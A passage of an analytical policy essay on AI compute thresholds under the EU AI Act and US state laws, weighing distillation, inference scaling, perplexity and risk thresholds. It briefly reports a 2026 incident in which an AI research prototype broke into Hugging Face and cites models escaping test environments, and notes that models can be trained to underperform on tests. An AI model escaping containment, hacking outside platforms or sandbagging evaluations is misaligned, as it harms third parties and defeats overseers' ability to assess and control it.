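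Alder may leave out failed experiments, even if they used more compute than the final run, if they improved the model only through what its engineers learned. If Alder reuses the parameters from an abandoned run, that run's compute counts. Exempting evaluations is sensible, because otherwise testing a model more thoroughly would bring a company closer to the threshold.

The exemption for *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a larger one, is harder to defend. A developer who copies the larger model's parameters must count all the compute used to train it, while one who copies its behaviour counts, at most, the compute used to generate the examples. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model outscored the largest Llama 3.1 model on generality, which shows how much ability the count can miss. But counting the larger model's compute would be hard in practice,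 since a developer who trains on a competitor's model through an API may not know how much compute went into it.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended a simpler count that includes only the large first run. They argued that the research linking compute to performance concerns that run, and that recounting after every round of fine-tuning would be burdensome. Fine-tuning also usually added only about 1% to the first run's compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They acknowledged that improvements after the first run could raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but wanted regulators to allow for this when setting the threshold.

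A year later, Heim co-wrote a study with Erben and others for the Joint Research Centre, which has the same main title but recommends a broader count. They would include by default all computation that directly updates the parameters of the deployed model, and exclude specific items by clear criteria. They say their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, before the recent wave of reasoning models. Apart from DeepSeek, the developers of these models have not shared details of how they divide their compute between training stages, so outsiders cannot check whether fine-tuning still adds only 1%. Until they can, the broader count is the safer choice.

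### When another company retrains the model

Under the Commission's one-third rule, Birch would normally become the provider of a new model only if it retrained Alder's 70-billion-parameter model with more than 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute. The Commission made the limit relative because the same retraining takes more compute on a larger model. An earlier version, as described by the law firm Pinsent Masons, fixed the limit for the top tier at a third of 10^25 FLOP.

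In practice, the relative rule depends mostly on the amount of training data. If Birch updates all the parameters, P is the same in both runs and cancels out. Alder used 15 trillion tokens, so Birch would have to use more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. Ten million job applications of 1,000 tokens each would total 10 billion tokens, only a five-hundredth of that.

If Birch neither knows nor can estimate how much compute Alder used, the limit becomes a third of the legal threshold for that kind of model. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model in the top tier and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. Alder's model is below the top tier, so Birch's limit would fall by a factor of more than 60, from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22. Birch should ask for Alder's compute figure before signing the contract.

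A company that exceeds the one-third limit when modifying a top-tier model becomes the provider of a new top-tier model and must notify the Commission. The Commission argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. But small modifications can change the risk too, such as removing a model's refusals, which takes little training and will normally stay far below one third. The Commission's underlying criterion is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third rule is only an indication of this. The Commission could therefore make an exception for a small but dangerous modification, though it has not explained how it would find such modifications.

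In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, another study that the Commission's science service ordered, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examine changes in behaviour instead. A regulator could test the original and modified versions of a model and compare their abilities or their answers to each question. This takes extensive testing, so the study also considers proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data or compute used in the modification. Researchers would first have to run experiments to find out how well these proxies predict a change in behaviour.

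Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical threshold and think there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They know of no technique to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model. The one-third rule therefore gives companies a number they can check, but it has little experimental support. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a journal article on the same problem, proposes a hybrid legal test in which compute is only one part.

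### Compute as a first filter

Despite these difficulties, Heim and Koessler consider compute the best available indicator for an initial selection of models. They give several reasons:

- **It is available early.** Companies plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start. They can test abilities only once there is a model, and count users only after release.
- **It is cheap to measure.** A company can calculate it from figures it already has.
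- **It is hard to disguise.** A company can train a model to do badly on a test without making it less capable. If it cuts the compute and keeps its methods the same, it normally gets a weaker model. The companies that rent out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
- **It excludes small developers.** At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million. These figures cover only the chips for the final run, not staff or experiments.

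The compute a company uses is hard to disguise, but the figure it has to declare is easier to lower. Distillation and the exemption for public data both reduce that figure without making the model much less capable. The protection for small developers also weakens as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At that rate, the $7 million run will cost less than $1 million by the end of 2030.

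They admit that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk, but each link is loose. They therefore want to use compute as a first filter. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to notify the authorities, test the model and protect its weights as a precaution. The test results would then determine which further safeguards the developer needs and which precautions it can drop as unnecessary. They compare this to American environmental practice, in which officials first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full risk assessment.

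Training compute is a crude measurement, but it is sound to use it as a first stage, because a mistake there means some tests and paperwork for a company and does not decide whether it may release its model. However, nobody has to run these tests on models below the threshold, so a dangerous one could go unnoticed.

Heim and Koessler thought the AI Act largely followed their approach, since providers can contest the classification and the code of practice can match safeguards to test results. They expected that a provider could free itself of its duties by showing through tests that its model poses no systemic risk, but guidelines the European Commission published a year later make this harder. Alder would mainly have to show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that its model is not among the most advanced. It could not argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission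 treats safeguards only as a way to meet the duties.

### 10^25 and 10^26

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 floating-point operations | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Enacted |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted |
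| Illinois, frontier-model law | 10^26 operations | Enacted |

Heim and Koessler explain the two main thresholds by comparing them with the models that existed at the time. In July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU that had been officially reported by its developer as exceeding 10^25. Outside estimates put a few others above that figure, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading existing models, which matches the Act's focus on the most advanced ones. Some developers had reported that these models had no dangerous abilities, and a threshold at this level lets an authority check those reports.

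The American order's threshold of 10^26 operations was aimed at future models, and no developer had officially reported a training run that large by July 2024. Such a high threshold burdens no company until one builds a model larger than any before it, when its abilities are hardest to predict. The risk is that an existing model below the threshold turns out to be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would have given a wider margin of safety but would have covered many models that were probably harmless.

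The order's separate threshold for biology was a thousand times lower. Specialised biological tools need roughly 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a threshold made sense for these tools, because there was little research on how their abilities grow with compute and a low threshold would cover many developers.

The three states use the same figure as the federal order, but it no longer has the same effect. Heim and Koessler report that the compute in notable training runs had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continued, a threshold just above the largest run in mid-2024 would have had models above it within about a year. The figure that the federal government chose for future models had probably become one for existing models by the time the states enacted it. (The state laws also use a developer's revenue to decide who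 owes the heaviest duties.)

The EU and American thresholds also count different operations. The order counted both integer and floating-point operations, as California does. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who found a way to train with integers could argue that its compute was zero. Heim and Koessler suggest that the EU refer to "operations" instead. The European Commission does, however, count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so a company cannot reduce its total by switching to less precise floating-point arithmetic.

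### Fixed and moving thresholds

A legislature could tie the threshold to the compute used in the largest training run, for example by setting it at one tenth of that amount, instead of fixing it. If the fourfold annual growth in training compute has continued, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in July 2024 that grew at the same rate would now be nearly 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to mark a certain level of ability should fall, because better training methods achieve the same ability with less compute. One meant to keep the number of regulated companies small should rise, because better methods and cheaper chips let more companies reach any given level. Heim and Koessler also see reason to raise the threshold if experience shows that the models just above it are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

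They also consider measuring *effective compute* instead, which is the amount a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with older methods. This accounts for better methods, but the figure depends on which performance test one chooses and can reveal how far a company's methods have advanced. They advise regulators not to use it yet.

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so it would have to rise as training runs grow. An office with limited staff could then concentrate on the models nobody understands yet. But suppose that Alder's model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and can plan an attack on a hospital's network. If a competitor then trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at one tenth of the largest run rises to 5 × 10^25, and Alder's duties end even though the hospital is no safer.

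A threshold that moves automatically would also be hard to plan for. Alder could not tell whether its own model would be covered without knowing the size of its competitors' training runs, which they may keep secret. A regulator could avoid most of these problems by announcing a new figure on a fixed date each year and applying it only to later models. Alder would then keep its duties for the model that can attack the hospital, and it would know the threshold for its next model.

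The AI Act sets a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP but defines high-impact capabilities relative to other models. The European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and also considers how far it exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model is slightly above the threshold in late 2026 should therefore have a good chance of getting it out of the top tier. But each provider has to make the argument separately, whereas a higher threshold would remove all such models from the tier at once.

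### The EU's review

The Commission can change the figure through a *delegated act*, which amends details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51(3) requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, which leaves the Commission considerable discretion over timing.

France asked in January 2025 for the EU's systemic-risk threshold to be updated by the time the duties for models began that August, the regulatory news service MLex reported (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, Germany had joined France in calling for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany were two of the three governments that had opposed binding rules for models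 in 2023.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and other experts also supported a revision and a way to rebut the presumption. They may not want the same revision as the two governments, since a revision could also add other indicators. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025.

The Commission has not moved quickly since then. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed the threshold review among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. In the spring, the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page described the threshold as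 "currently under review". By early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act changing it, so 10^25 still applies.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would align the EU with the American states, and the presumption would no longer cover models such as the largest Llama 3.1. The Commission could still designate models below the new threshold individually. But the same internal note listed the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside, though LexisNexis adds that they might still follow in 2026. If the Commission raised the threshold before working out those criteria, it would rely more on individual designations while companies still had little idea how it would make them.

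## How well training compute tracks capability and danger

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model that took less compute to develop than lawmakers expected, or catch a harmless one that took more. The European Commission saw signs of both problems in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the leading American ones. Out-Law's *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that large numbers of models were probably above the EU's threshold and that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

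Raising the compute threshold spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. As an invented example, suppose that 100 models are on sale and ten of them could plan a serious attack on a hospital's network. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might catch 40 models, including eight of the ten, while one of 10^26 might catch 12, including five. The higher threshold would spare 25 harmless models and miss three more dangerous ones. To get real figures, an authority would have to test the models below the threshold as thoroughly as those above it, and no law requires that. Most of the available evidence is about how closely compute tracks general ability, which is only an indirect measure of danger.

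### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding better ways to train models. They change the design of the network, choose better text and tune the settings of the training run, so that they reach a given ability with fewer operations. Researchers call this *algorithmic progress*. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

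Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP today to plan the attack on the hospital, and r is 3. Two years from now, the same ability would take 10^25 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a ninth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. After a little more than four years, it would take less than 10^23 FLOP, the amount the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

A factor of 3 is close to the best-known estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Their estimates give the following results for an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP at the start:

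| Compute halves every | Yearly factor | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

Newer research points towards the faster end. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the results of many tests on one scale and estimated a higher rate than earlier work did, though the estimates are broadly consistent. Both studies predate the models of 2026, and there are signs that progress has sped up since.

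A single yearly factor for algorithmic progress may exaggerate how quickly small developers catch up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested important innovations in small training runs and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. A company training with 10^25 FLOP may therefore gain a lot from a new method that does little for a university group training with 10^22.

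Defenders of compute thresholds can also point out that large developers benefit from better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that better methods let more developers reach an existing ability and let the developers with the most compute reach new ones. A new dangerous ability should therefore usually appear first in a very large model, which a threshold will cover, and spread later to models trained with less compute. If so, the authorities get a year or two of warning, even though the threshold eventually stops covering the ability.

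This is a good defence if the most capable models use the most compute and the authorities act on the warning. A hospital that learned in 2026 that large models could break into its network would have until about 2028 to prepare for small models that could do the same.

### DeepSeek and its pupils

DeepSeek's case shows how far below the threshold a leading model can fall. Its V3 model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

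6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with a third of the compute set by the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and a thirtieth of that set by the American one. It then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. The total would have reached 10^25 only if the reinforcement learning had used twice as much compute as V3's training. The Commission could still designate a model below the threshold by its own decision, but it would have to notice the model first, which the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

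DeepSeek also used R1 to help train smaller models. One started as a Qwen model with about 14 billion parameters, which the Chinese company Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on roughly 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens per example, the fine-tuning data would come to 4 billion tokens, less than a four-thousandth of what Alibaba had used.

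The distilled model scored higher on generality than the largest Llama 3.1 model in the tests by Burden and colleagues. By the usual formula, the distilled model took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model 3.8 × 10^25, about 24 times as much. Under its compute threshold, the EU presumes that the Llama model belongs in the top tier but makes no such presumption about the distilled model, even though the distilled model did better on this measure of ability.

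A law that covers capable teacher models can only restrict distillation indirectly if the teacher is above the threshold, and in this case the teacher, R1, was apparently below it too. Even if R1 had been above the threshold, anyone could have downloaded its weights for free and used them to generate the examples.

### Computation at the time of use

A user can also get better results from a finished model by using more compute to run it. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and a user can run many attempts in parallel. Neither adds to the training compute, so the model's legal classification stays the same.

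Suppose that Alder's 70-billion-parameter model finds a working way into the hospital's network in one attempt out of 100. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99^n:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Running 500 attempts of 100,000 tokens each takes 7 × 10^18 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. This is roughly a millionth of Alder's training compute. An evaluator who made ten attempts would most likely have seen no successes.

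The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Failed attempts may alert the hospital, and real attempts are not fully independent. Extra attempts also help only if somebody can recognise a success. Recognising one is easy for a break-in or a proof, but much harder for a new pathogen, which someone would have to make and test.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines the consequences for regulation of using more computation for inference (running a finished model). He sees a problem for thresholds based on training compute, whether a company spends this computation while customers use a model or during training, to produce better training material. When it is spent during customer use, the most impressive abilities are expensive each time someone uses them, so a wealthy user of a modest model may be more dangerous than a poor user of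 a better one. When it is spent during training, the ability ends up in the model's parameters and is cheap to use afterwards.

The EU's accounting rules deal with part of the second case, because providers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and, under the general rule, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. No accounting rule could deal with the first case, because Alder can't know during training whether a customer will buy one attempt or 500.

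Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI capabilities began to improve faster around the time when developers started to spend more on inference, rely more heavily on reinforcement learning and release models that produce reasoning tokens. These changes came within a few months of one another, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. One of Epoch AI's four measures, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a programming test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, how dangerous a recent model is may depend a good deal on how many attempts and tools its user can provide.

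### Claude below the American threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave the most direct evidence so far against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. In a post that the news site Digg reproduces, he stated that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP.

DeepSeek came close to the leading models with much less compute, but it was catching up with abilities that others already had. McCandlish's statement concerns models that were among the first to reach a new level of ability, so it weakens the argument that new abilities will appear above the threshold before they spread to smaller models.

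In California, a developer must publish a report on its testing when it releases a new frontier model. A model counts as frontier only if its training used more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained one such model is a frontier developer, but its models below the threshold are still not frontier models. Anthropic publishes test results for its models anyway, but a competitor with a similarly efficient model below the threshold could lawfully publish nothing about it.

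McCandlish's statement leaves several things open:

- "Below 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25. In the first case, a slightly lower threshold would have caught the models. In the second, a lawmaker would have to go down nearly to the EU's level.
- The total depends on what Anthropic counts. If it trained a released model on the output of a larger, unreleased one, the larger model's compute might not be in the figure, and the ability would have come from a bigger run after all.
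- A model can advance the frontier in writing or programming without becoming any better at helping someone make a weapon.

Even so, the range between 10^25 and 10^26 is now hard to interpret. It includes the largest version of Llama 3.1, which anyone could download in July 2024, and, unless Anthropic is extraordinarily efficient, some of the leading models of 2026. A threshold below or above this range can't distinguish between them, because it covers either all of them or none.

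### Predicting OpenAI's own code

OpenAI published a different measure of its progress on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which is another way of expressing the loss described earlier. (Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants it to inform shared safety standards.)

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that a model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. If the loss is L, the perplexity is e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The typical probability it gives to the correct token is e^−L.

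OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others follow from the definition:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
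| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

A model that does groundbreaking mathematics is thus seven percentage points better than GPT-4 at predicting the next token. Nobody could have predicted the mathematical ability from that number beforehand, and the same difficulty arose in predicting skills from loss.

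METR used OpenAI's figures to calculate how fast log-perplexity is falling. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of models released since 2022, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

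The standard curve for loss would suggest instead that improvement slows over time. If the number of parameters (P) and the amount of training data (D) each grow by a constant factor every year, the terms A / P^a and B / D^b each shrink by a constant percentage, so loss falls by less each year. A sudden acceleration needs an unusually large increase in compute, better methods or both.

If OpenAI simply used far more compute, its new models are far above any compute threshold and the law works as intended. But if it found better methods, competitors that learn them can build similar models with less compute. OpenAI's chart plots log-perplexity over time, and Raschka says he would love to see it plotted against training compute.

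*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers an explanation that combines the two. gw writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released two years of research results at once in March 2026 and began using computing capacity it could not exploit before. If so, the 7.1 reflects one company catching up on delayed work, and extending the line into 2027 would be a mistake. gw presents this as the hypothesis that alternatives must improve on, not as an established fact. It fits the sudden change in February 2026 well.

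In the older part of OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He infers that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after the large first run and from the shift to reasoning models. A regulator who counted only the first run's compute, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, would have had little sign of that progress. The EU's broader count includes the later training, but not the longer reasoning when the model is used.

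The measurements have weaknesses. The held-out text is small, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Perplexity also leaves out a whole stage of training because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

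### How much comes after pretraining

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much models improve by other means. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He calculated each base model's log-perplexity on new text and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. He then fitted an equation to predict the score from log-perplexity and release date.

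Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models of the period. About 52% of the yearly gain (plausible range 35% to 75%) therefore occurred without the base model getting better at predicting text. The results were similar for code, web text and other material, which answers part of Ord's objection.

For a compute threshold, this implies that a developer can start from a base model of the same quality a year later and get a substantially better product. Some of the improvement takes compute that the law counts, such as compute for reinforcement learning, and some doesn't. Ivanov doesn't separate the two, and he isn't sure that his result applies to the leading closed models. He also has data on only 19 models, which is too few to support much more than a straight-line fit.

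According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noticed that OpenAI's log-perplexity broke from its trend in 2026 while two broader measures of capability did not. METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A sevenfold acceleration in predicting text therefore doesn't mean that abilities are growing seven times as fast. Unlike a compute count, perplexity reflects better training methods, but both miss much of the later progress.

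### Break-ins that California did not count

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested California's law as well as the EU's. California said the incident did not meet its reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

Most of the law's reporting categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and all of them apply only to frontier models, a status that depends on training compute. If OpenAI had trained its research prototype with 9 × 10^25 operations, too few for a frontier model, the same break-in would not have counted even if people had died. It would be odd for a reporting duty to depend on this, because the intrusion into Hugging Face would be the same however much compute was used to train the model.

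State Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have gone with the original draft, SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required reports of some incidents in which a model acted on its own and raised the risk of serious harm, even if nobody was hurt, so Wiener has a point about harm. But SB 1047 also started at 10^26 operations and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, so it would have missed an efficient model, as the present law does.

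California's government has since proposed going further. On 18 November 2026 it published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by the state's Government Operations Agency with advice from four outside experts. The report recommends wider incident reporting, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

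It also recommends baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would give every AI company some duties, even below the 10^26 threshold, and so would cover the models that the threshold misses. It would also bring back the problem with the European Parliament's 2023 text, which had no threshold either. Reporting would work better than testing as a universal duty, because a company that has no incidents has nothing to report.

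### Large and harmless

The best-known critique of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments had not justified their choice of 10^25 or 10^26 with evidence.

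One of Hooker's examples is Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed a year later. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters, but it was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and the Llama model on 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model 7.2 × 10^23, so Falcon used about five times as much compute. The example is therefore stronger evidence against parameter count than against compute, which is a better indicator because it also reflects the amount of training data. A fivefold error within a year is still large for a legal test.

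Hooker also points out that different kinds of output take very different amounts of compute. A video generator may need an enormous training run yet be unable to plan an attack. Training on more languages raises a similar problem. Suppose that Alder doubles its training text from 15 to 30 trillion tokens, mainly to serve speakers of all the EU's official languages. Its training compute rises to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which crosses the EU's threshold, even though the extra text may have improved the model's Estonian without making it any better at hacking.

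Compute thresholds most often raise false alarms about models whose abilities are no longer new. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, nobody knew what such a model could do, so there was good reason to test it. A new model of the same ability would now add almost nothing to the risk, because people can already download better ones. But a developer who trained one with 2023 methods would need about as much compute as GPT-4 did, and so would still start in the top tier.

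The number of models above the threshold is growing. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. In the same year, Kumar and Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Forecast total by the end of 2028 (90% range) |
|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 |

The forecast was that each year would add more models than the one before. If the total grows at a steady percentage rate from 30 in mid-2025 to the forecast range, it should now be between about 50 and 80. This is consistent with MLex's April 2026 report that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. An exact count is impossible because many developers don't publish their compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, spending and performance.

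The forecast for 10^26 is more doubtful. xAI's Grok 3 probably exceeded that figure in early 2025, and forecasters could reasonably expect most models from the other leading developers to exceed it too. McCandlish's statement suggests that at least one of those developers often didn't need that much compute.

The burden on companies also grows more slowly than the number of models, because a dozen companies account for a large share of the models and can reuse much of their testing and security work from one model to the next. The AI Office, however, needs more time for 80 models with different abilities than for 30, and time spent on outdated models leaves less for new ones. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. This would remove most of the false alarms due to age, but it would also stop covering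 older models that are still dangerous.

### What a compute threshold can still do

Hooker's conclusion is too strong if crossing the threshold only leads to a review of the model, but about right if the threshold is used to decide which models are dangerous.

| Task | Can a compute threshold do it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Give notice of a very large run before it starts | Yes | The developer knows the planned compute, and there is no model to test yet |
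| Keep most universities and small companies out | Yes, for now | A run of 10^25 FLOP still costs millions, though the price is falling |
| Choose models for a first round of tests | In part | It misses distilled and unusually efficient models |
| Show that a model below it is safe | No | DeepSeek's R1 and some Claude models reached a high level with less |
| Decide which incidents a company must report | No | The harm doesn't depend on the size of the training run |
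| Decide how long a model's duties last | No | Compute never changes, while the models around it improve |

Advance notice is the most valuable of these because no other indicator can provide it. Perplexity comes closest, since developers can forecast it from smaller runs, but the forecast depends on private methods and an outsider can't check it against a record of rented chips. Perplexity's advantage over compute is that it reflects how efficiently compute is used. For that reason, a METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz and speaking personally, thinks it is a much better guide.

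If crossing a threshold only obliges a developer to notify the authority, a false alarm means little more than filling in a form, so a legislature can set the threshold low. The EU's threshold of 10^25 would probably have covered the Claude models that California's definition leaves out. Covering DeepSeek's V3 would have required a threshold of about 3 × 10^24, and covering the distilled Qwen model would have required about 10^24. With a threshold of 10^24, the authority would receive a great many notifications, most of them about models that are no cause for concern, and it would need something other than compute to sort them.

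## Capability evaluations as the test

Testing could sort the models that compute can't, because it measures what a model can do. But the term "capability evaluation" covers several different measurements. Suppose the AI Office wants to know how worried to be about Alder's model and the hospital. A *general capability score* combines results in subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, and shows whether the model is among the most advanced. A *dangerous-ability test* puts the model in a simulated hospital network and records whether it breaks in. A *risk estimate* predicts how many real hospitals people will break into with the model's help, which depends on the model, criminals, safeguards and hospital IT departments.

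The AI Act's top tier is based on general capability, while developers' own safety policies mostly refer to dangerous abilities. Legislators ultimately care about risk, but it is by far the hardest of the three to measure.

### From acceptable harm to a test score

Other industries often start by setting limits on the risk of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. For a nuclear plant, British regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year.

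These are *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. A *capability threshold* describes an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and requires extra safeguards for any model that has it.

A regulator can derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that it will tolerate one extra successful attack on a hospital per year because of Alder's model. It expects criminals to make 1,000 attempts and Alder's safeguards to stop 90% of them. If the model succeeds in 1% of the remaining attempts, the expected number of successful attacks is:

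1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

The capability threshold is therefore a success rate of 1% in a realistic test. If the safeguards stop half of the attempts, the threshold falls to 0.2%. If they stop 90% but criminals make 10,000 attempts, it falls to 0.1%.

Nobody has good figures for the number of attempts or the strength of the safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues call current risk estimates "highly unreliable". They recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that level to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide what risk is acceptable. A company also has an incentive to produce a low risk estimate.

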